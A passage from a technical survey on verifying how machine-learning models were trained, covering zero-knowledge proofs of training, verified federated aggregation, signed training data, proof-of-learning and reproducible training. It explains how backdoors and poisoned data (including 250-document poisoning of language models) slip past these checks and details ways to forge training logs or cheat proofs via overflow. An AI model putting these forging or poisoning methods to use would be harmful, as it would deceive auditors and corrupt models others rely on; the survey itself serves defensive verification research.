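| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds | 1,682 seconds |

These are calculations, not measurements of complete training rounds. With 100 clients, ten times as many parameters add only about a third to the time for creating the proof, which looks odd because, according to the paper, the main parts of the work grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The checking times grow as expected. If that continues, checking the main proof for ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters and 100 clients, would take roughly 16 minutes per round.

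Hospitals that spend months collecting scans could probably live with that. Phones could not, though an outside auditor could check the proofs for them.

### Hiding the updates from the server

In *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026), by contrast, the server adds up masked updates without filtering them and returns a masked sum, which the clients unmask themselves. The server has access to neither the individual updates nor the finished model.

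To check the sum, the clients hash the masked result and use the hash to generate a random vector V. Each client sends the dot product of V and its own update, again masked. The dot products must add up to the dot product of V and the combined update. Suppose three clients have the updates (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1), which add up to (6, 3), and V is (4, 7). Their dot products with V are 15, 25 and 5, which add up to 45, and the dot product of V and (6, 3) is also 45.

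Earlier systems such as VerSA also use vectors, but the clients agree on them in advance and must keep them secret from the server. A server that knew beforehand that V would be (4, 7) could add (7, −4) to the sum. Their dot product is zero, so the false result (13, −1) would still give 45. In EIFL, any change to the masked sum changes its hash and therefore V, so the server cannot choose an error to fit the vector, and the clients can let it see V. The check adds only one signed number to what each client sends, however large the model.

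Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and do not deliberately help the server forge a result. EIFL can therefore certify a poisoned sum, as VeriFL can.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses several servers to combine privacy with a verified filter. Clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a secret random number. The servers jointly decrypt only the multiplied values, which they can sort and compare faster than encrypted ones. The system supports Krum, trimmed means and FLTrust, and it keeps updates private and makes the result verifiable as long as at least one server is honest. However, multiplying every value by the same number preserves their ratios, so a server that learned one client's true value might be able to work out the others.

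### What a proved filter adds

A server using an ordinary filter can drop a rival hospital's update and claim it was an outlier, or accept an accomplice's update that should have been rejected. Requiring the server to prove that it applied the same public threshold to every update prevents both.

The proof does not make the filter better at recognising attacks. The filter can still accept backdoors on rare inputs and updates designed to resemble honest ones, and it can still reject updates from an honest hospital with unusual patients. In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, that hospital would not find out, because the proofs hide exclusions from the clients. The server could leave the hospital's updates out of the model in every round and still produce a valid proof each time that it had followed the rules.

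## Can the training itself be proved, and tied to data that someone vouches for?

Cryptographers can now prove that a model was trained on a committed dataset, both for image classifiers with millions of parameters and for the fine-tuning of language models with billions. But a single training step often takes minutes to prove, and a full run can have many thousands of steps. The proof also doesn't establish where the data came from, so some designers combine it with signed records of the data's origin.

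### One training step as equations

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the length of a stay by multiplying a patient's severity score by one parameter, w, which is currently 1.53. The next patient has a score of 2.20 and stayed 4.36 days. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the score. The learning rate is 0.10.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the trainer stores every value in fixed-point form, here as a number of hundredths: 153, 220, 436 and 10. The product of two such values is 100 times too large, so the trainer divides it by 100 and rounds down. The training step then consists of these calculations:

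1. **Forward pass:** 153 · 220 = 33,660 = 100 · 336 + 60. The trainer drops the remainder, and the prediction is 336, or 3.36 days.
2. **Backward pass:** The error is 336 − 436 = −100, and the gradient is −100 · 220 / 100 = −220.
3. **Weight change:** The learning rate times the gradient is 10 · (−220) / 100 = −22. Subtracting this from 153 gives 175, so the new w is 1.75. Without rounding, it would have been about 1.749.

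The trainer commits to the private numbers, including the intermediate ones, and proves that all the equations hold. It must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Otherwise, it could claim a prediction of 300 with a remainder of 3,660.

That check is not enough, because numbers in a proof system wrap around. If they wrap around at 100,003, the false prediction 1,336 with remainder 63 gives 100 · 1,336 + 63 = 133,663, which counts as 33,660. The trainer could then pass off a prediction of 13.36 days as correct. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a cheating trainer can exploit this kind of overflow in many proofs about machine learning, so their XGBoost system also checks the range of intermediate results.

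### Long sums and awkward functions

A real training step involves millions of multiplications or more, mostly in products of large matrices. Each entry of such a product is a long sum, which most provers for large language models check with the sumcheck protocol in only a few short rounds.

Suppose the prover claims that the four numbers 2, 3, 1 and 6 add up to 12. It first writes them as the values of one formula,

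f(x, y) = 2 − x + y + 4xy

where x and y are each 0 or 1. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 7, add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 3, for which 5 + 2x is 11. The prover sends f(3, y) = −1 + 13y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −1 and 12, add up to 11.
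3. The verifier picks a random y, say 2, for which −1 + 13y is 25. The prover uses its commitment to show that f(3, 2) really is 25.

A prover that claimed a total of 13 would have to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to defend another false claim in the next round, and finally a false value of f, which the verifier would catch by checking it against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the prover still has to process all the terms.

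Neural networks also use functions that sums and products cannot easily express, such as exponentials. For these, the prover can use a public table of every permitted input with its correct output, and show that each pair it used appears in the table. Suppose each pair is encoded as a single number, the table contains 3, 5 and 8, and the prover used 3, 3 and 5. It commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, which is 2, 1 and 0 times. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7, and the prover shows that

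1/(7 + 3) + 1/(7 + 3) + 1/(7 + 5) = 2/(7 + 3) + 1/(7 + 5) + 0/(7 + 8)

If the prover had used a 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/11 and the two sides would almost certainly differ.

### From one step to a whole run

Allen and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023. Peng and colleagues describe Garg and colleagues' system as practical for simple models such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. According to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for a model with about 1,000 parameters the system needed about an hour for the commitments and ten minutes for the proof, which took up 350 megabytes.

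Sun and Zhang moved on to neural networks in *zkDL* (2023). They designed a special proof for the forward and backward passes of ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. *zkDL* also allows the trainer to prove all the layers, and several training steps, in parallel. During training, each layer must wait for the output of the one before it, but by the time the proof is made, the trainer already knows every layer's input and output. For a network with eight layers and 10 million parameters, *zkDL* reports less than a second of proving per batch of 64 examples. Peng and colleagues give tens of seconds for networks of this size, so the figure may depend on the version or the set-up.

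If every step has its own proof, the verifier's work and the amount of data grow with the length of the run. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, describe, avoids this by recursion. Let W_t be the model after step t, B_t the batch used in that step and π_t the proof that goes with it. The proof π_t establishes two facts:

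W_t = Step(W_{t−1}, B_t)

Verify(π_{t−1}, W_{t−1}) = accept

Checking a proof is a calculation, so the prover can write the check as equations and include it in the next proof. The third proof, for example, covers the third step and the validity of the second proof, which covers the second step and the validity of the first proof. The verifier therefore needs only the last proof. The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to run.

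Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier. Each training step used 16 examples and took 15 minutes to prove. This was 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs and needed 27 times less extra memory. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 0.13 seconds to check, however long the training lasted.

At this rate, proving one pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which has 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days. If a contract called for 100 passes, proving them all would take almost nine years. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested combining the proofs in a tree instead of a chain, which should let several machines prove different steps at once. This would shorten the wait but not the total work.

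The times for Kaizen and *zkDL* are not directly comparable, despite the large gap between them, because the networks, batches and hardware differ and Kaizen's proofs also cover the checking of earlier proofs.

### Proving the result of training without repeating it

A prover can sometimes avoid following the training program step by step. To prove that a list has been sorted, for example, it is enough to show that the new list is in order and contains the same numbers as the original.

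ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues, applies this idea to XGBoost. That program builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. Proving this directly would be expensive because the program sorts the records into branches that must stay secret, and each tree depends on all the trees before it. ZKBoost starts from the finished trees instead:

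1. It runs every training record through the trees to find the final branch it reaches in each one, and the prediction after each tree.
2. It uses these results to add up, from the final branches back to the root, the totals that XGBoost would have used to choose its splits.
3. It checks that every split was the best one available and that every final branch has the right value.

Once the predictions are known, the prover can check all the trees in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that this check accepts a model exactly when the agreed training program would have produced it. They also fill pruned branches with dummy values, so the proof does not reveal the shape of the trees.

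The agreed program has to be a fixed-point version of XGBoost, because ordinary floating-point results can vary between computers. On real datasets, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard version's. ZKBoost also omits some features of commercial XGBoost systems, such as special handling of missing values. For random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, the ZKBoost paper reports that its method was three to six times faster than Sparrow, an earlier system.

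### Fine-tuning a language model

Language models are much larger, but fine-tuning them with LoRA changes only small added matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves all three parts of a fine-tuning step: the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the added matrices. The original weights stay fixed, but the proof has to cover them because both passes use them.

Exponentials are a particular problem because a table of every possible input would be enormous. Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits and give each digit its own table with 65,536 entries. For example, in decimal digits, e^(−37) is e^(−30) · e^(−7), so one table for the tens and one for the units can replace a table of all numbers from 0 to 99.

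On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, proving a training step on a single example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Proving the fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 69 hours, or about 223 hours if the trainer had to repeat all the commitments at each step.

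Liao and colleagues report that the verifier needs less than four seconds per step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which shares Wang as an author with the first paper, reports slower checking for the same system, which it calls VeriLoRA. Checking took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving. The slowest proof took 327 seconds, so checking it would take at least 45 seconds. The original figure may therefore be too optimistic for longer texts.

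### Proofs from the clients of a federation

In a federation, each client would have to prove its own local training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this, along with a proof that the updates were combined correctly. Its practical version converts fractions to whole numbers and replaces more complicated functions with Taylor expansions, which use only addition and multiplication. For example, e^x is roughly 1 + x + x²/2. At x = 0.1 this gives 1.105, which is almost exact, but at x = 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1. The clients therefore have to agree on the approximation as part of the training program and check that the model still learns well with it.

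Clients can prove their work at the same time, so ten hospitals need not take ten times as long as one. But if a single hospital trains on 8,000 scans per round in batches of 16, proving the 500 steps at Kaizen's rate would take more than five days. A phone that joins for a few minutes while charging could not finish such a proof in that time.

Proving only a sample of the steps takes less computation. Liao and colleagues describe VeriML, an earlier system in which the trainer commits to its intermediate models and later proves steps that the verifier picks at random. If the trainer cheated on 5 per cent of the steps, proving 60 of them would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling works well against a trainer that skips work to save money, but badly against sabotage, because an attacker could plant a backdoor by replacing the model in just one step. Checking 60 of 3,125 steps would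 have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding that replacement.

Some systems prove a narrower fact about training. VeriDP, included in Xia and colleagues' comparison, proves that each training step limited the influence of every example and added the declared privacy noise. Proving this took up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. Such a proof could stop the RING attack if clients cannot choose the random numbers themselves.

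The name "proof of training" can also mislead. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, use it for a mechanism that judges clients by how well their models perform. A client could pass such a test with a model it obtained without doing the required training.

### Signed data

All these proofs work for any dataset the trainer commits to. A model can be tied to trustworthy data only if somebody vouches for the records before training begins.

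Digital signatures are the basic tool for tying data to someone who vouches for it. Suppose several medical laboratories sign every test result they issue. A hospital can then prove in zero knowledge that each record in its committed dataset has a valid signature from an approved laboratory, without revealing the record or which laboratory signed it. This prevents the hospital from inventing 10,000 patients to collect a reward, unless a laboratory helps it.

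A source can publish one commitment to its whole collection instead of signing every record. The trainer then proves that each record it used belongs to that collection, for example with the tree of hashes that Berghoff describes.

Processing signed data, even just cropping a photograph, changes it and so invalidates the signature. Either the trainer has to prove that it processed the signed original in the agreed way, or whoever processed the data has to sign the result and take responsibility for it.

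An approved list also limits which records a trainer may use but doesn't require it to use any particular ones. A trainer could pick the records that suit its purpose and repeat some of them many times. Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can even build a backdoor by choosing among clean, correctly labelled pictures. The proof therefore has to cover the selection of records too.

### Fine-tuning with a data policy

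Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine these elements with a proof of training. Their system has four main parts:

- **A manifest** lists the approved data sources, their licences, the processing steps and a quota for each source. Commitments bind the data to this list.
- **A verifiable sampler** selects the batches. In its public form, anyone can repeat the selection. In its private form, the trainer proves that it followed the rules without revealing which records it used.
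- **Training proofs** show that only the LoRA matrices changed and that they changed according to the agreed procedure.
- **Recursion** combines the proofs for single steps into one for each epoch, and then into one for the whole run.

Suppose the manifest limits customer chats to 30 per cent of each epoch. A counter records how many chats the trainer has used, and the trainer cannot produce a valid proof once the counter exceeds the limit. The sampler could also block attacks that reorder the data, as long as the trainer cannot choose the random seed.

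Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The fixed-point calculations raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent, making it slightly worse at predicting text. They also report no quota violations, as expected if the proofs work.

These results need confirmation. They seem several times better than those of *zkLoRA*, but the two systems cannot be compared without the size of the model, which Xia and colleagues list as not reported. The proofs also ran on two to four large graphics processors instead of one.

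Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask the provider to compute a function, such as the number of records from a particular website, and prove that the result is correct. The function could be a search for poisoned examples. The auditor would then know that the provider ran the search, but not that the search found every poisoned example.

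### Who vouches for private data?

A company that trains on licensed text can ask the publishers to sign it, but in a federation, often only the client can vouch for its own data. A hospital, for example, may take the scans, write the diagnoses and sign both. Its signature shows who is responsible if a record is false, but is not independent evidence that the record is true.

A second party can help if it has its own knowledge of the record. An outside laboratory could sign a blood test, and an insurer could confirm that a patient's stay took place. A scanner could sign each image with a key stored inside the machine, making it harder for the hospital to alter images later. But the scanner's signature would not cover the diagnosis, so the hospital could still flip labels by entering false diagnoses.

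A device's signature also doesn't show whether someone arranged the scene. A camera that signs its pictures would have put a valid signature on Gu and colleagues' photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, because nobody had edited the picture. Similarly, a keyboard app could sign the text that a phone's owner typed, but the owner can type anything.

Each additional witness also creates problems. The insurer would have to know or learn that the patient is in the dataset, and many small clients have no suitable witness. Public text is not much easier. Akgül and colleagues cite earlier findings that widely used text collections have missing or ambiguous licence and authorship information. Without reliable authorship records, it is hard to know whose signature to ask for.

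### When an approved source is poisoned

An honest source can publish poisoned data without knowing it. Suppose a manifest lists an online encyclopaedia as an approved source, and an attacker edits some of its articles. If the encyclopaedia signs its current text, the poisoned articles get valid signatures, and the trainer can still prove that it used only approved data.

A manifest can prevent one version of this attack, in which the attacker changes a web page after somebody approves it but before the trainer downloads it. The manifest has to include a hash of the page, not just its address, so that the trainer must use exactly the approved version. This doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when it was approved.

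Quotas offer little protection against an attacker who needs only 250 documents, as in the tests by Souly and colleagues. In their largest training set, a 1 per cent quota for an untrusted forum would admit about 1.55 million documents of similar length, more than 6,000 times the number the attacker needs. A quota that admitted fewer than 250 would be so small that the trainer might as well leave the forum out.

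Signed records are more useful after someone discovers the attack. Investigators can use them to find which source supplied the poisoned documents, which other models used that source, and who approved it. The developers can then remove the source and retrain.

### Proving an outcome instead

The zkLLMPoT system by Liang and colleagues avoids the cost of proving training by proving how the finished model performs on a test. Despite the "PoT" in its name, which stands for "proof of training", it does not prove that any training took place. Liang and colleagues say that they exclude the backward pass and the weight changes from the proof. It works as follows:

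1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next word, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and reports the result, with a proof that the committed weights produce it.

The order matters because a trainer that knew the texts in advance could tailor the model to them, as in the audit attacks by Luck and colleagues. The weights remain secret.

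The usual measure is the sum of −ln p over the words in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the sum is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. Lower values mean better predictions. An auditor can also compare the result for two groups of people, or measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Checking took less than half a second. These figures cover the main operations of the model. The researchers timed the operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, with some estimates for the larger models. They did not time a complete audit of a real model.

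The proving times also leave out the commitment to the weights. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, committing to the largest model's weights would take about half an hour, though the trainer needs to do it only once. If an auditor tested that model on 10,000 texts of this length, as in the earlier calculation for a fresh sample, the proofs would take about 15 days on one processor.

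An outcome proof can expose a trainer that did no useful work. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could easily check whether a model had improved this much, but not whether the trainer had run all the epochs in the contract, had used the customer's data or had bought a suitable model from someone else.

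A test without the trigger also misses a backdoor, so the trainer can truthfully prove a good score for a backdoored model. Choosing the test texts after the commitment doesn't help, because the auditor still doesn't know which trigger to include.

Customers who receive the finished weights don't need such a proof, because they can run the test themselves. The method is useful when a provider wants to keep its model secret, for instance when a regulator examines a commercial chatbot. Even then, the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and the regulator would need some assurance that the chatbot uses an equivalent model.

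### Costs compared

The table lists the reported proving times. The systems used different hardware, precision and batch sizes, so the times allow only a rough comparison of speed.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | What the prover shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | – | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | The model results from the agreed training |
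| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Graphics processor | Under 1 second per batch of 64 | Training steps are correct |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | – | 15 minutes per batch of 16 | All steps so far are correct |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | – | 328 seconds per step | Training is correct, with later answers to auditors |
| *zkLoRA* | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One A100, 80 GB | 122 to 249 seconds per example, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | A LoRA step is correct |
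| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, size not reported | Two to four 80 GB graphics processors | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | LoRA steps are correct and the data follow the policy |
| VeriDP | Networks with up to 11.2 million parameters | One processor core | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example | Training included the declared privacy protection |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One A100, 40 GB | 41 to 59 seconds per text | The model achieves a stated result |
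| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion parameters | One A100, 40 GB | 131 seconds per text | The model achieves a stated result |

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, partly because graphics processors are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to keep or recompute every intermediate value. Proving one step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory across all layers, and the proof fits on one processor only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

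Better hardware could reduce these times, but no single operation takes up most of the time in every system. In the *zkLoRA* measurements for the 7-billion-parameter model, proofs about the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time for proofs about the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. A chip that speeds up only one kind of calculation may therefore help with short texts but make little difference to long ones. Of the 20 specialised accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three came with test results for machine-learning models, and all three used image networks much smaller than a modern language model.

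## Can re-running the training or secure hardware replace a cryptographic proof?

Repeating a training step takes far less computing than proving that it was done correctly. But whoever repeats it has to see the data, and different computers may get slightly different results because they round numbers in a different order. Secure hardware, which signs a statement about the program it ran, avoids both problems, but the recipient must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

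### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a trainer keep a log of its work, which a verifier can check by repeating parts of it. The log contains the model's parameters after every k steps (the checkpoints), the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier then does the following:

1. It tests whether the starting parameters look like random draws from the agreed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
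2. In each epoch, it picks the Q largest changes between one checkpoint and the next.
3. It repeats the k steps behind each of these changes.
4. It accepts the log if every result is within a distance δ of the trainer's checkpoint.

In the hospital example, the model starts at 10 and moves halfway towards each record. With the records 12 and 14, the trainer logs 10, 11 and 12.5. A verifier that repeats the second step on its own computer might get 12.49. If δ is 0.1, the verifier accepts the step because the two results differ by only 0.01.

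The tolerance is necessary because these small differences build up. In a poster on the scheme, Jia and colleagues report that the error in repeating a single step is close to zero, but randomness grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also found the first test so sensitive that the parameters failed it after fewer than ten training steps.

The verifier checks the largest changes because honest training steps tend to be small, while inserting someone else's model into the log creates a large change.

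Logging adds little computation but takes a lot of storage. Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 78,200 steps. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the log takes up about 8 gigabytes for a small image model with 270,000 parameters. The same number of checkpoints would take up about 220 terabytes for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

The verifier also sees most of the data. Jia and colleagues calculate the expected share as

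1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

where S is the number of steps per epoch and E is the number of epochs. In the example, S is 391. If the verifier checks the five largest changes per epoch, it repeats 13 per cent of the steps, but it will have seen about three quarters of the data after ten epochs and practically all of them after 200.

The scheme is meant to show that a trainer did the computation it claims, either to settle who owns a model or to check untrusted workers. By its definition, a forgery succeeds only if it takes less work than honest training. That definition fits free-riders, who want to avoid the work, but a saboteur may be willing to do as much work as an honest trainer.

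### Forging the log

Jia and colleagues had no proof that forgery was expensive, only experiments in which several strategies failed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found cheaper ones. In their main attack, the forger already has a finished model and invents a history for it:

1. It draws random starting parameters and rearranges them to resemble the finished model. If the final values are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.2 and the random draws are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.4, it puts them in the order 0.5, −0.4, 0.1. They are still random draws, so they pass the first test.
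2. It invents checkpoints between the start and the finish, each less than δ from the last.
3. It alters the training examples slightly until training on them hardly changes the model.

When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the model stays almost where it was, and the next checkpoint is within the tolerance.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack depended on lenient settings. Zhang and colleagues had used a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1 in one test, but the verifier, not the forger, chooses those numbers. The attack failed when both were ten times smaller. All seven designers of proof-of-learning co-wrote this second paper, which then broke their scheme more thoroughly.

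Their simplest attack logs a learning rate close to zero and leaves the data unchanged. In the hospital example, a forger that wants to claim the model 12.5 logs the checkpoints 10, 10.05, 10.10 and so on. The verifier starts at 10, repeats the step with the tiny learning rate and is still at 10. The logged 10.05 is within the tolerance of 0.1. Fifty such steps reach 12.5, and 400 would reach 30. The forger does no training, and in tests on two image datasets its logs passed even when the verifier checked every change. A customer that prescribes the learning rate could presumably reject such a log, but in a dispute over ownership the trainer chooses the settings.

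A second attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking the largest changes. If the verifier checks five per epoch, the forger makes five real updates with a large learning rate and invents smaller ones for the rest of the epoch. The verifier always picked the five real updates to check.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the update. If g is the update in the log and g' is the verifier's own result, the verifier accepts only if

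‖g − g'‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g'‖)

With α = 1, this stopped all the forgeries known at the time. In the example, g is 0.05 and g' is almost zero, so the log fails. The rule still leaves room for sabotage. An honest step from 11 with the record 14 moves the model by 1.5. A trainer that logged a move of 2.9 would pass, because the difference, 1.4, is less than 1.5. A smaller α would leave less room, but nobody knows how to set the best threshold or prove that it is safe. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished model can find a valid history for it with less computation than training takes.

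### Swapping the data afterwards

A trainer might also run the training correctly but lie about which data it used. In data forging, the trainer keeps the real checkpoints but replaces a batch in the log with a different one that would have produced nearly the same update. It could do this to deny having used a patient's record, for instance, or presumably to hide its use of a poisoned batch.

Finding a replacement batch is easy with one parameter. If the hospital model moves halfway towards the average of each batch, a batch with stays of 11 and 15 days has the same effect as one with 12 and 14. In a real model, the replacement has to match the change in every parameter at once. Most published attacks draw many random batches from the rest of the dataset and keep the closest match.

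Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors that data forging attacks leave with the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. Across several kinds of network and data from tables, images and text, the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier that bases its tolerance on the differences between honest runs can detect them.

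Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a perfect forgery is possible. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, but a forger needs one that is a valid batch, with whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and a proper label for each picture. They conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it. Their result is therefore reassuring about existing attacks but does not rule out better ones.

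### Fixed seeds and signs of memorisation

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal than proof-of-learning. It aims to let a regulator or customer verify which data produced a model, even if the trainer is willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

One of their tools is a random seed that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. The trainer commits to the seed in advance, and so can't pick a convenient starting point or arrange the examples to steer the model towards a chosen result.

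Another is a test of whether the trainer really used the examples it lists. Models temporarily fit the examples they have just seen better than similar ones they haven't. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on d)

If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.2 and the loss on a listed text is 2.9, the score is 0.3. If the log is honest, the score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text. This pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

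The verifier can also estimate how many examples the trainer skipped. It measures the jump for a sample of unseen texts and finds the value that the lowest 10 per cent fall below. If the trainer used all the listed texts, very few of them should fall below that value. If 2 per cent do, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth (2/10) of that part of the data.

These tests need only a small sample of examples and can use as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training. The verifier can then use the rest of its computing budget to re-run the suspicious parts. Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch all the practical attacks on proof-of-learning that had been published at the time.

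They call the methods heuristic, and the verifier needs access to both the data and the model. They also say an efficient check will almost certainly miss a forged dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a model.

### Making different computers agree

A verifier would need no tolerance if it could reproduce the training exactly. But graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of processor add the parts in different orders, which can change the result because of rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Over thousands of training steps, such differences lead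 to different trained models.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer and the auditor calculate with extra digits and round their results at regular points. This removes most differences, but results close to a rounding boundary can still round in different directions. If the trainer gets 2.5001 and the auditor gets 2.4999, the results round to 3 and 2. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

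If the auditor copied every rounding decision, it would introduce new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 1.9999 and rounds up to 2, an auditor that computes 2.0001 and copies the decision to round up would get 3. The trainer therefore logs only the decisions for values close to the halfway point between two rounded results.

With this method, three different Nvidia graphics processors produced identical models, both for ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and for GPT-2, with 117 million. An auditor can then settle a dispute as follows:

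1. It repeats the training and stores a hash of each checkpoint in a tree of hashes, as the trainer did.
2. It compares the single hash at the top of the tree with the trainer's. If they match, the training was correct.
3. Otherwise, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they differ.
4. A judge with a modest computer can repeat that short stretch and see who is wrong.

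With 78,200 checkpoints, finding the first difference takes at most 17 comparisons, and the parties can compare hashes instead of whole models. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage to get a low error rate.

The approach is called optimistic because nobody repeats the training unless someone challenges the result. A customer that finds its model behaving strangely can hire an auditor. But the customer may not notice a well-hidden backdoor, so it would also need to order audits at random. The auditor must have enough computing power to repeat the whole run and permission to see the data.

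### Hiring more than one trainer

A customer can give the same job to two trainers from the start instead of waiting until it suspects cheating. If they return the same model, the customer accepts it. If not, the customer needs to find out which one is wrong without much computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, based on refereed delegation, an older idea. The system guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, however many others cheat. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, the company behind some of the open training networks described earlier.

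Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The trainers send hashes of their checkpoints to the referee, who finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Both trainers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps where the hashes first differ, saving a checkpoint after each one. This identifies the first disputed step, and each trainer has repeated only about 5 per cent of its run.

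The referee, which can be the customer, then compares hashes of the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications. At the first one that differs, there are three possibilities:

- **Different operation:** the referee checks which one belongs to the customer's model.
- **Different input:** the referee traces the input back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation on which both trainers agree.
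- **Different output:** the referee performs that one operation itself.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

They also solve the rounding problem differently. Their software library, RepOps, makes every processor add numbers in the same order, so the trainers have no rounding decisions to log. For GPT-2, those logs take 18 megabytes per training step. But a fixed order leaves parts of the processor idle. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on a smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA took 126 per cent longer. By comparison, Srivastava's method adds 20 to 40 per cent for GPT-2.

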